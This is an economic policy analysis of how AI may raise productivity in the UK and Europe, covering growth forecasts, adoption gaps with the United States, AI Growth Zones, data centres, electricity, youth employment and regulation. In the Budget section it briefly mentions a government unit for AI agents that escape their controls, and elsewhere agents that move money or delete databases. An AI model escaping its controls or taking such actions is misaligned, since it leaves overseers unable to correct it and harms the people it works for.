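The 2024 estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel had to rely on trials of tools from 2023 or earlier. The measures of exposure to AI are about as old. BCG cites *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), which rated job tasks by whether the language models of the time could greatly speed them up. BCG's forecast does not allow for better models, but the OECD's scenarios do.

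Models have improved a great deal since then. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that pace, it would double ten more times in three years, and models would handle projects that take one person about 15 years.

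Progress like this should raise two of the inputs. More work becomes exposed, because a model that can produce and revise a whole analysis helps with more of a job than one that can only write a paragraph. The saving also grows, because people spend less time giving instructions. If exposure in the low case doubled to 40% and the saving rose from 25% to 40%, better models alone would raise the ten-year gain in output per hour from 1.25% to 4%. If firms also adopted AI for 60% of the exposed work instead of 25%, the gain would be nearly 10%, so most of the increase from the low forecast to the high one depends on how widely firms use AI.

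Adoption also responds to better models, but more slowly, and METR's tests leave out much of what delays it. The tests use software tasks, whose results are unusually easy to check. A model that succeeds at half of its three-day tasks is also awkward to use, because someone has to check which ones it got right.

Frey expects this problem to grow as AI systems start to act on their own. An agent that moves money, files paperwork or deletes a database can do far more damage than a chatbot's wrong paragraph before anyone notices. He thinks companies will need reliable records of where a claim came from and what an agent did, and that courts, insurers and compliance departments will adapt far more slowly than AI companies release new models. A federal judge in Texas, for example, now requires lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted text against traditional legal sources. Frey also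 warns that companies which stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts will later run short of people who know enough to check AI's work.

Most of these obstacles delay the gains without reducing what AI could eventually add, so they support a low forecast over five years more than over ten or fifteen.

Physical work also limits what AI can add. A language model cannot lay bricks or wash a patient, so the value of AI depends partly on how much of this work an economy can get done. Suppose AI did half of all work for free. Under the same production formula as in the software example, output would rise by only 26% if the same people as before did the other half, but by about 150% if everyone AI had replaced could move into it. A formula for software development is a poor guide to a whole economy, so the exact numbers mean little. But they show how much the gains depend on whether an accountant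 who loses their job can become a nurse or an electrician, and how long that takes.

### Which countries stand to gain most?

Misch and colleagues expect richer European countries to gain more than poorer ones. In their most optimistic scenario, productivity rises by as much as 5% in Norway and by just under 2% in Romania. Richer countries have more of the office work that AI can do, such as finance and software development, and their higher wages make it more profitable to save labour.

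Wages affect whether an AI tool is worth buying. Suppose a tool costs €6,000 a year and can do a quarter of an accountant's job. A Norwegian firm that spends €80,000 a year on an accountant would buy it, because the tool could take over €20,000 of work. A Romanian firm that spends €20,000 would not, because the tool could take over only €5,000 of work. If the price fell to €3,000, both firms would buy it. Misch and colleagues find that cheaper AI would raise the gains everywhere. In this example, the lower price changes only the Romanian firm's decision, so falling prices may eventually help poorer countries catch up.

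AI is unlikely to stop central Europe from converging with the west in the meantime. If the optimistic figures refer to the same five years as the main forecast, Norway would gain about 0.6 percentage points a year more from AI than Romania. By comparison, output per worker has recently grown about 2.2 percentage points a year faster in Poland than in Germany.

According to the Economics Observatory, the UK may do better than most because its economy relies more on services, it regulates new technology more permissively, and conditions in its labour market raise the return from replacing workers with machines. Services make up about 80% of the UK's output and nearly 85% of its jobs, and much of this activity is in finance, law, accountancy and consultancy. This fits the survey evidence that Britain's mix of jobs favours AI use.

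The labour-market argument is less convincing. The tax and minimum-wage rises of April 2025 made staff more expensive, but the OBR expects no growth in real earnings in 2027 or 2028. At the start of 2026 there were fewer than half as many vacancies per unemployed person as four years earlier, and firms have less reason to automate when staff are easy to find. If firms replace workers who then don't find other jobs, output per hour can rise without national income rising.

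All three advantages help the UK more against France or Germany than against the United States, which has a large service sector, few federal rules on AI and higher wages than the UK.

Dupont and Pollack-Joyce ask whether AI will shift economic activity towards industries where the EU is weak, as computing did. They doubt that any country apart from the United States and China will win a significant share of the market for the most advanced models. Industry shares give a rough idea of the possible effect on the growth gap. Makers of digital goods and services produce 12% of market output in the United States and 8% in the euro area. If AI raised their productivity growth by 5 percentage points a year in both places, it would add 0.6 points to overall productivity growth in the United States and 0.4 in the euro area, widening the gap by 0.2 points a year. The effect would be larger if these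 industries grew faster in the United States or took a bigger share of its economy.

Dupont and Pollack-Joyce nevertheless conclude that using AI matters more than making it, and they are fairly hopeful about Europe's use of it. By their figures, the typical EU country ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, and the United States ranks 51st. But those messages include personal ones, and in the matched surveys Americans use AI more at work than Europeans do.

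### Would it narrow the gap?

Workers in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed save 61% as much time with AI as Americans do, and British workers save 78% as much. The table shows what would happen if these proportions lasted for ten years and all other growth were equal.

| | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the United States | 1.25% | 12% |
| Gain in the euro area | 0.8% | 7.3% |
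| US lead over the euro area (now 26%) | 27% | 32% |
| Gain in the UK | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| US lead over the UK (now 31%) | 31% | 34% |

The more powerful AI turns out to be, the more Europe's lag in using it widens the gap with the United States. With the low inputs, the lag hardly matters. With the high inputs, the American lead over the euro area grows by more than five percentage points, although every economy is much better off than without AI. If Europeans fully caught up with American use, the lead would return to 26% but would not fall below it.

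Gains from invention could widen the gap further. Misch and colleagues think the largest long-run benefit may come from AI speeding up research, which would raise the growth rate permanently rather than lift productivity once. They cite an estimate that this could add 1 percentage point a year to American productivity growth, and they expect a substantial but smaller gain in Europe.

Equal gains from AI would not change the existing difference in growth. Output per hour across the whole economy is growing about 1.3 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in the euro area. To keep the gap from widening, AI would have to add 1.3 points a year more in the euro area than in the United States. That is nearly all the gain Dupont and Pollack-Joyce expect for Europe if it adopts AI quickly, so the United States would have to gain almost nothing. The UK's recent growth is only about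 0.4 points behind, so a modest advantage in AI would be enough to stop its gap from widening, but the United States currently has the advantage.

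## Should governments speed up the use of AI to raise growth?

In January 2026 the British government said it wanted the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and in July the EU invited bids to build up to seven giant AI data centres with public support. Nobody has yet shown that policies like these raise productivity. They are hard to judge together because backing AI can mean building computing capacity, helping firms use AI well, or loosening rules that slow it down. The evidence is most favourable for helping firms, although governments have hardly tested this. It is weakest for the claim that more data centres will make the rest of the economy more productive.

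### What the UK and the EU are doing

Keir Starmer's government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. A year later, it reported that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions (UK government, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). The best-known result is the five AI Growth Zones, where data-centre developers get quicker planning decisions and grid connections. They are in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Lanarkshire, and north and south Wales. According to a UK government paper from November 2025, operating costs will be lower in zones where extra demand would help the energy system run efficiently.

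The government has announced much more money for computing than for helping firms use it.

| Purpose | Public money announced by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity by 2030 | £2 billion |
| Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies | up to £500 million |
| TechFirst, a technology skills programme | £187 million |
| AI adoption and skills in the five Growth Zones | £25 million (£5 million each) |

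(The table leaves out BridgeAI, a programme that helps businesses start using AI.)

Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Starmer as prime minister, set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance in July, as the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced. His government's first Budget, in October, gave more of its AI money to safety than to growth. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, set aside more than £700 million for AI, about two thirds of it for biosecurity, cyber security, the AI Security Institute and a £40 million unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls. For growth, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £60 million for investment in British AI companies and £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs.

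Healey also offered developers of "strategic" data centres help with grid connections if they cover the energy costs they create, agree a plan for local investment, and provide apprenticeships and lasting jobs. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), which sets out the offer, estimates that the UK will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030.

EU policy is split between the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which is mainly about computing and data, and its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which is about getting companies and public bodies to use AI. The most expensive item is the "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced AI models. The EU opened its call for seven of them on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). It hopes to combine more than €10 billion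 from the EU and national governments with another €20 billion of private money, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. But Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened, and that the chips would still be American. EuroHPC JU, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, was still describing the gigafactories as a future project in its notice for a November webinar, *EuroHPC AI Factories Calls* (2026).

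Even the full €30 billion would be less than 5% of what analysts expect five American companies to spend on capital projects in 2026. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, €30 billion would buy about 0.85 gigawatts of AI capacity.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating the technology. The obligations for most "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, would apply by December 2027 instead of from August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028.

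### Promised investment and finished buildings

The UK government reports that AI Growth Zones have generated £28.2 billion of investment and will create more than 15,000 jobs. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* treats both figures as commitments and forecasts. Some projects have moved ahead, including one in Lanarkshire with a £300 million financing deal to expand one data centre and build another. Progress elsewhere is uneven, and there is too little evidence to say how much of the activity would have happened anyway.

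The job figure is particularly weak. In a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), an MP asked how many of the jobs were in construction, how many were permanent and how many were indirect. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave only the total. The campaign group Foxglove, which worked with the *Financial Times* on an analysis of the figures, calls the calculations behind them shoddy. Even if all 15,000 jobs were created, they would make up about 0.04% of British employment.

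Many of the planned data centres may never open. CITP, a British centre for research on trade policy, counted 2.0 gigawatts of working data centres of all kinds in the UK at the end of 2025, with 0.87 under construction and 10.88 announced or permitted. Even if all the sites then open or under construction were devoted to AI, the UK would have less than half of the 6 gigawatts it wants by 2030. The research group Science Works later found that builders had started on only 13% of planned capacity, and that more than two fifths had no announced tenant, according to Koopman's *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026). Some of the announced investment may also not be new. Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* investigation that described the industry as "riddled" with "phantom investments".

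The lack of tenants is the more worrying finding. A government can fix slow planning and grid connections, but it can't easily create customers for British computing when firms can rent the same capacity abroad.

Growth Zones are too new to evaluate properly, so the nearest evidence is from enterprise zones, where governments offered tax breaks and simpler planning to attract firms to struggling areas. Dods cites a review by the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, which found mixed evidence on whether local residents gained jobs or income and limited evidence that nearby areas benefited. A data centre employs far fewer people than most businesses in an enterprise zone, so its local effects could well be smaller.

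### Why governments are in a hurry

Europe was slow to make good use of computers in the 1990s, which helped open the productivity gap with the United States. According to an Atlantic Council article by Hung Tran, wide adoption took 60 years for the steam engine, 32 for electricity, and 15 for personal computers and the internet. Tran argues that governments should actively encourage lagging firms to copy the leaders instead of waiting.

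If the whole process of adopting a technology happens a year sooner, the benefit is one extra year of the full gain, however gradually the gains build up. With the low inputs used earlier for the next decade, AI eventually raises UK output per hour by 1.0%, so adopting it a year sooner is worth about £30 billion. With the high inputs, the gain is 9.4%, worth around £280 billion. Either sum is far larger than the money in the Budget. The calculation doesn't show whether a government can speed up adoption by a year, or even by a month. British firms doubled their use of AI in two years with little public help, so part of any subsidy would go to firms that were about to adopt it anyway.

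Ageing makes the case for speeding up the use of AI more urgent. The Draghi report projected that by 2040 the EU would be losing close to 2 million workers a year, almost 1% of the people now in work. If output per hour kept growing at the euro area's recent rate of 0.8% a year, total output would then roughly stand still while the number of pensioners rose. AI could help to make up for the lost workers, though it can do little of the physical care that an ageing population needs.

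Governments also need growth to balance their budgets. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government meets its main borrowing rule in 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare. The OBR expects AI to add perhaps 0.1 percentage points a year to growth on average over the forecast. On its estimates, losing that boost would add roughly £8 billion to annual borrowing, more than half of that margin.

That gives ministers a reason both to want AI to work and to be optimistic about it. Koopman reports that the Treasury cited OECD estimates in the Budget that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade. The bottom of that range is twice what the OBR assumes for 2030 in its forecast for the public finances. The two figures cover different periods, but the Treasury chose some of the highest estimates available.

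AI could raise growth most by speeding up research, which would lead to further gains, but this effect has the least evidence behind it. Misch and colleagues point to drug development as a field where AI has already helped. But Europe can also benefit from research done elsewhere, as when a European hospital uses a medicine that an American laboratory discovered with AI. An early start matters most for gains that don't spread between countries, such as a firm's experience of reorganising its work.

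The disadvantages of being late are a much better reason for governments to speed up the use of AI than to speed up the construction of data centres. A company that learns to redesign its work around AI keeps most of what it has learned when a better model is released, whereas a data centre full of 2026 chips loses value quickly.

### Do data centres raise growth?

Data centres need a lot of capital and very few people. Dods cites a proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland that would create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. The average British worker works with about £120,000 of capital.

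A building like this greatly raises measured output per hour. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, the owner of a 200-megawatt AI campus must earn about $1.1 billion a year to replace IT equipment that lasts five years. A 7% return on the whole investment would take almost another $0.6 billion a year. All of this income counts as British output if the campus is in Britain.

Thirty such campuses would make up the 6 gigawatts and add about $50 billion a year, or 1.3% of UK GDP. If they opened over four years, output per hour would grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster, which is roughly what AI now seems to add through all its uses in British workplaces. But very little of the money would stay in the country. Most would buy replacement chips from abroad or go to shareholders, and CITP finds that a few global companies own or control almost all of the UK's data centres. Ireland has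 the same problem on a larger scale.

So a government that brought in many data centres could report faster productivity growth without making most people much better off. Builders and electricity suppliers would still earn money, and English councils with a Growth Zone can keep all the extra business rates for 25 years. These are reasons to allow data centres whose owners cover their own costs, but not good reasons to subsidise them.

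Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords asking for the government's own assessment of how large data centres affect regional growth. The minister replied with an estimate from techUK, the technology trade body, that data centres contribute £4.7 billion a year. That is about 0.16% of GDP, and it measures the industry's size, not its effect on other firms. The minister also said that data centres raise productivity across the economy by making AI and cloud computing possible. This is true of data centres in general, but they don't have to be in the UK, since a solicitor in Leeds can use a model that runs in Dublin or Virginia.

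#### Electricity

Six gigawatts of data centres running at full power all year would use about 53 terawatt-hours of electricity, around a sixth of what the UK now consumes. Whether this raises other people's bills depends on how much new grid infrastructure it requires.

Suppose a country spends £30 billion a year on its grid and other fixed costs, and its customers use 300 terawatt-hours. Covering those costs takes a charge of 10p per kilowatt-hour. If data centres add 50 terawatt-hours of demand without requiring more grid spending, the charge falls to 8.6p. If they require another £5 billion a year, it stays at 10p, and if they require £8 billion, it rises to 10.9p for everyone. HM Treasury expects new data centres to help spread fixed costs, and its covenant makes developers responsible for any energy costs they create. But a large new customer can also raise the wholesale price by making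 expensive gas plants run more often, and it is difficult to charge any one user for that.

A shortage of grid connections is the more immediate problem. Koopman reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data centre in Essex after delays in securing power. According to Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in the energy and construction newsletter *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, the national queue has shrunk from more than 700 gigawatts to 283. Even so, 210 of the 340 projects with a protected connection date will have the date or the connection point changed. If strategic data centres go to the front of this queue, factories and housing estates may wait longer.

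The argument that public resources could do more elsewhere is most persuasive for data centres. Private companies pay for most of them, so the government mainly gives up scarce grid capacity and planners' time. Housing and factories need these too, and the evidence that slow planning and weak infrastructure hold back British productivity is older and broader than the evidence that AI raises it. Expanding the grid for everyone would also help data centres, and ministers would not have to guess which industry would use it best.

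#### Dependence on American suppliers

A related worry, that Europeans will pay for AI and Americans will earn the profits, is accurate but has little bearing on whether to use AI. If a British firm pays an American company £1,000 a year for a service that saves it £3,000 of work, refusing the service would keep the £1,000 in Britain but leave the firm £2,000 a year worse off.

The objection is stronger if the supplier later raises its price, or if the American government cuts off access. HM Treasury's case for domestic data centres is mostly about such risks. It argues that the health service and the armed forces can't rely entirely on computers overseas, and that domestic capacity gives the UK more options if computing power becomes scarce globally. This protection can be worth having even if it lowers growth a little. But a data centre in Essex with American chips, an American model and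 an American owner protects the UK against only some of the risks.

### Helping firms use AI well

Firms that add a chatbot to existing routines tend to gain little, and most of the larger gains seem to need reorganisation. This is a reason for governments to encourage reorganisation, although critics sometimes treat it as a reason not to push for faster adoption at all. For Europe, van Ark recommends giving more weight to "horizontal" policies, which help firms in every industry to absorb new methods. National governments would run most of these. He is more cautious about "vertical" support for chosen industries or technologies, such as the gigafactories, and thinks the EU should keep it selective and tie it to performance.

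The British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026) contains similar arguments from several contributors. Nisreen Ameen, a professor at the University of Reading, titles her chapter "Britain's AI problem is not adoption. It is capability". Tran writes that about 70% of American firms failed in their attempts to move to digital ways of working because they lacked a clear strategy, managed the change badly or met resistance from staff.

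It is less clear what governments can do about this. Differences in how much employers encourage staff to use AI statistically account for most of the gap in use between Europe and the United States, and governments cannot provide that encouragement on managers' behalf. The evidence on training is mixed. Training was associated with larger gains at European firms that used AI, but in the worker surveys training by itself was not associated with wider use. The UK government plans to teach AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce. It had delivered over a million courses by January, but that figure doesn't show whether the courses changed how people work.

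Pushing AI on the weakest firms could harm them. The AI adviser in the Kenyan trial lowered the revenue of struggling entrepreneurs, and small European firms showed no clear gain from AI. The firms Tran most wants to reach may be the least able to benefit without other help.

The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) sets out independent plans for speeding up adoption in key industries, with a "pro-worker approach". The government could test whether such plans work before spending heavily on them. BridgeAI expects to help thousands of businesses. If more firms apply than it can take, it could choose among them by lottery, then compare sales, hours and wages at the firms it accepted with those it turned away over the following years. This would cost little and provide better evidence on adoption policy than any now available.

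The public sector needs the same discipline. AI now helps read a third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and about 1,000 officials in 22 councils use a government tool that writes up meetings. These figures, too, measure only use. In Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency*, the head of the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, asked who was making sure that licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant delivered the expected gains. Departments now pay every year for software they used to buy once.

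A small gain would cover such a cost. If a licence costs £300 a year and an official costs £40,000, the licence pays for itself by saving 0.75% of the official's time, or 18 minutes a week. British workers report saving more than twice that on average, even counting those who never use AI. But the saving is worth something only if the official uses the time well, and few departments would know whether that happens.

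### Will young workers lose out?

Faster adoption could leave fewer jobs for people starting their careers, because AI is good at the drafting and research that firms used to give to juniors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Small Danish firms showed a similar pattern.

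The British evidence is more limited, and few businesses yet report needing fewer staff because of AI. Any effect is also hard to separate from falling vacancies and from the tax and minimum-wage rises of April 2025. Those rises most affected shops and restaurants that employ many young people, whereas an AI effect should appear mainly in office jobs. Comparing employment among young accountants and young waiters would therefore help to separate the effect of AI from that of the tax and wage rises.

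Over a longer period, productivity growth can cut employment if lower prices don't attract enough extra demand, as Van Ark notes. Suppose AI halves the labour in a legal contract and competition halves the price. Employment in the industry is then multiplied by 2^(e−1), where e, the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If e is 0.5, they buy 41% more contracts and employment falls by 29%. If e is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many and employment rises by 41%. Job growth is therefore more likely in software, where lower prices may greatly increase demand, than in tax preparation, where people are unlikely to buy much more.

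AI could raise or lower wages. European firms that used AI paid more, but this may only be because they needed more skilled staff, and the pay figures exclude anyone they did not hire. If Frey is right that there will be a shortage of people able to check AI's work, less entry-level hiring would eventually hurt growth too.

None of this settles whether governments should slow adoption. A British firm that held back to protect its trainees might lose customers to a foreign rival that did not. Helping young people into other work seems more promising, but it is expensive, and the £10 million a year in the Budget is for studying the problem. Misch and colleagues suggest helping people move to growing firms and regions through cheaper housing, easier recognition of qualifications and pensions that workers can take with them.

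### Would looser rules help?

Misch and colleagues warn that rigid regulation could prevent Europe from achieving even the moderate gains they expect from AI. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that AI-specific rules have held back AI use. The AI Act's high-risk obligations were not yet in force when the main surveys took place. Danish and Romanian firms work under the same EU law, but Danish firms are about eight times as likely to use AI. They are also more likely to use it than British firms of similar size, although the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

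Rules might still limit AI use indirectly. A company's lawyers, worried about data protection law, may tell managers not to let staff use a chatbot, and this would show up in the surveys as a lack of encouragement. Firms may also have held back in expectation of the AI Act. The surveys can't rule out either possibility.

Rules unrelated to AI, such as strict employment protection and differing national standards, probably matter more than AI rules. Misch and colleagues mainly emphasise completing the single market. A single set of rules for the whole EU would cut costs without making anyone less safe, whereas simply removing rules could reduce safety. Postponing part of the AI Act does not change employment protection or the differences between national standards.

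Some companies want clearer guidance as much as fewer rules. In *Autumn Budget 2026* (Callegari, 2026), a round-up of reactions from the technology industry, Nik Kairinos of the company RAIDS AI says businesses have adopted AI so fast that governance has not kept up, and asks for clear guidelines. He has a stake in the subject, but his reasoning is sound. A bank that doesn't know who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake may decide not to use one. Delay can prolong that uncertainty if firms suspect lawmakers will change the rules again.

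Rushing AI into use has other risks besides the errors that Frey describes. A serious failure in a hospital or a bank might turn the public against uses of AI that work well. HM Treasury accepts part of this argument, saying that the economic benefits depend on infrastructure and businesses that can withstand AI-enabled threats. Supporters of faster adoption reply that existing methods also produce errors, and that a doctor who waits for a perfect diagnostic tool will miss illnesses that an imperfect one would have caught. Each argument can be right for some uses, so a single policy for all AI seems a mistake.

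Regulators can also test a rule before they change it. The UK's proposed AI Growth Lab is a "sandbox", in which companies try out products that current rules hinder while regulators supervise them. In January it was still at the call-for-evidence stage. The medicines regulator already runs something similar for medical AI, and the financial regulator has one that it built with Nvidia. Sandboxes are slow and small, but unlike a general postponement of rules, they can show whether a particular rule prevents harm or only delays a useful product.

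### Disagreements about values

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes. Researchers can find out whether adoption programmes raise sales per hour, whether data centres push up bills, and whether firms that stop hiring graduates start again later.

People could agree on the effects of faster adoption and still disagree about whether governments should encourage it. Suppose it would make the UK 1% richer in 2035 but leave 100,000 young people in worse jobs than they would otherwise have had. Some would think that worthwhile, particularly if taxes on the extra income paid for better schools and hospitals. Others would say that a government should not impose the loss on people who had no say in it, or should at least compensate them first.

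National independence raises a similar problem. Economists can estimate what it costs to run AI in Britain instead of renting it from abroad, and security officials can guess at the chance of losing access. But how much income to give up to protect against a loss of access that is unlikely but would be serious is a political choice.

The benefits of a data centre spread across the country, but the noise, pylons and demand for water are local. The covenant says host communities should have a meaningful say in how the benefits are designed and shared, but it doesn't offer them a veto on the building itself. Burnham has promised to move economic decisions out of London, yet he has also brought AI policy closer to his own office. If a region turned down a strategic data centre, he would have to choose between local and central control.
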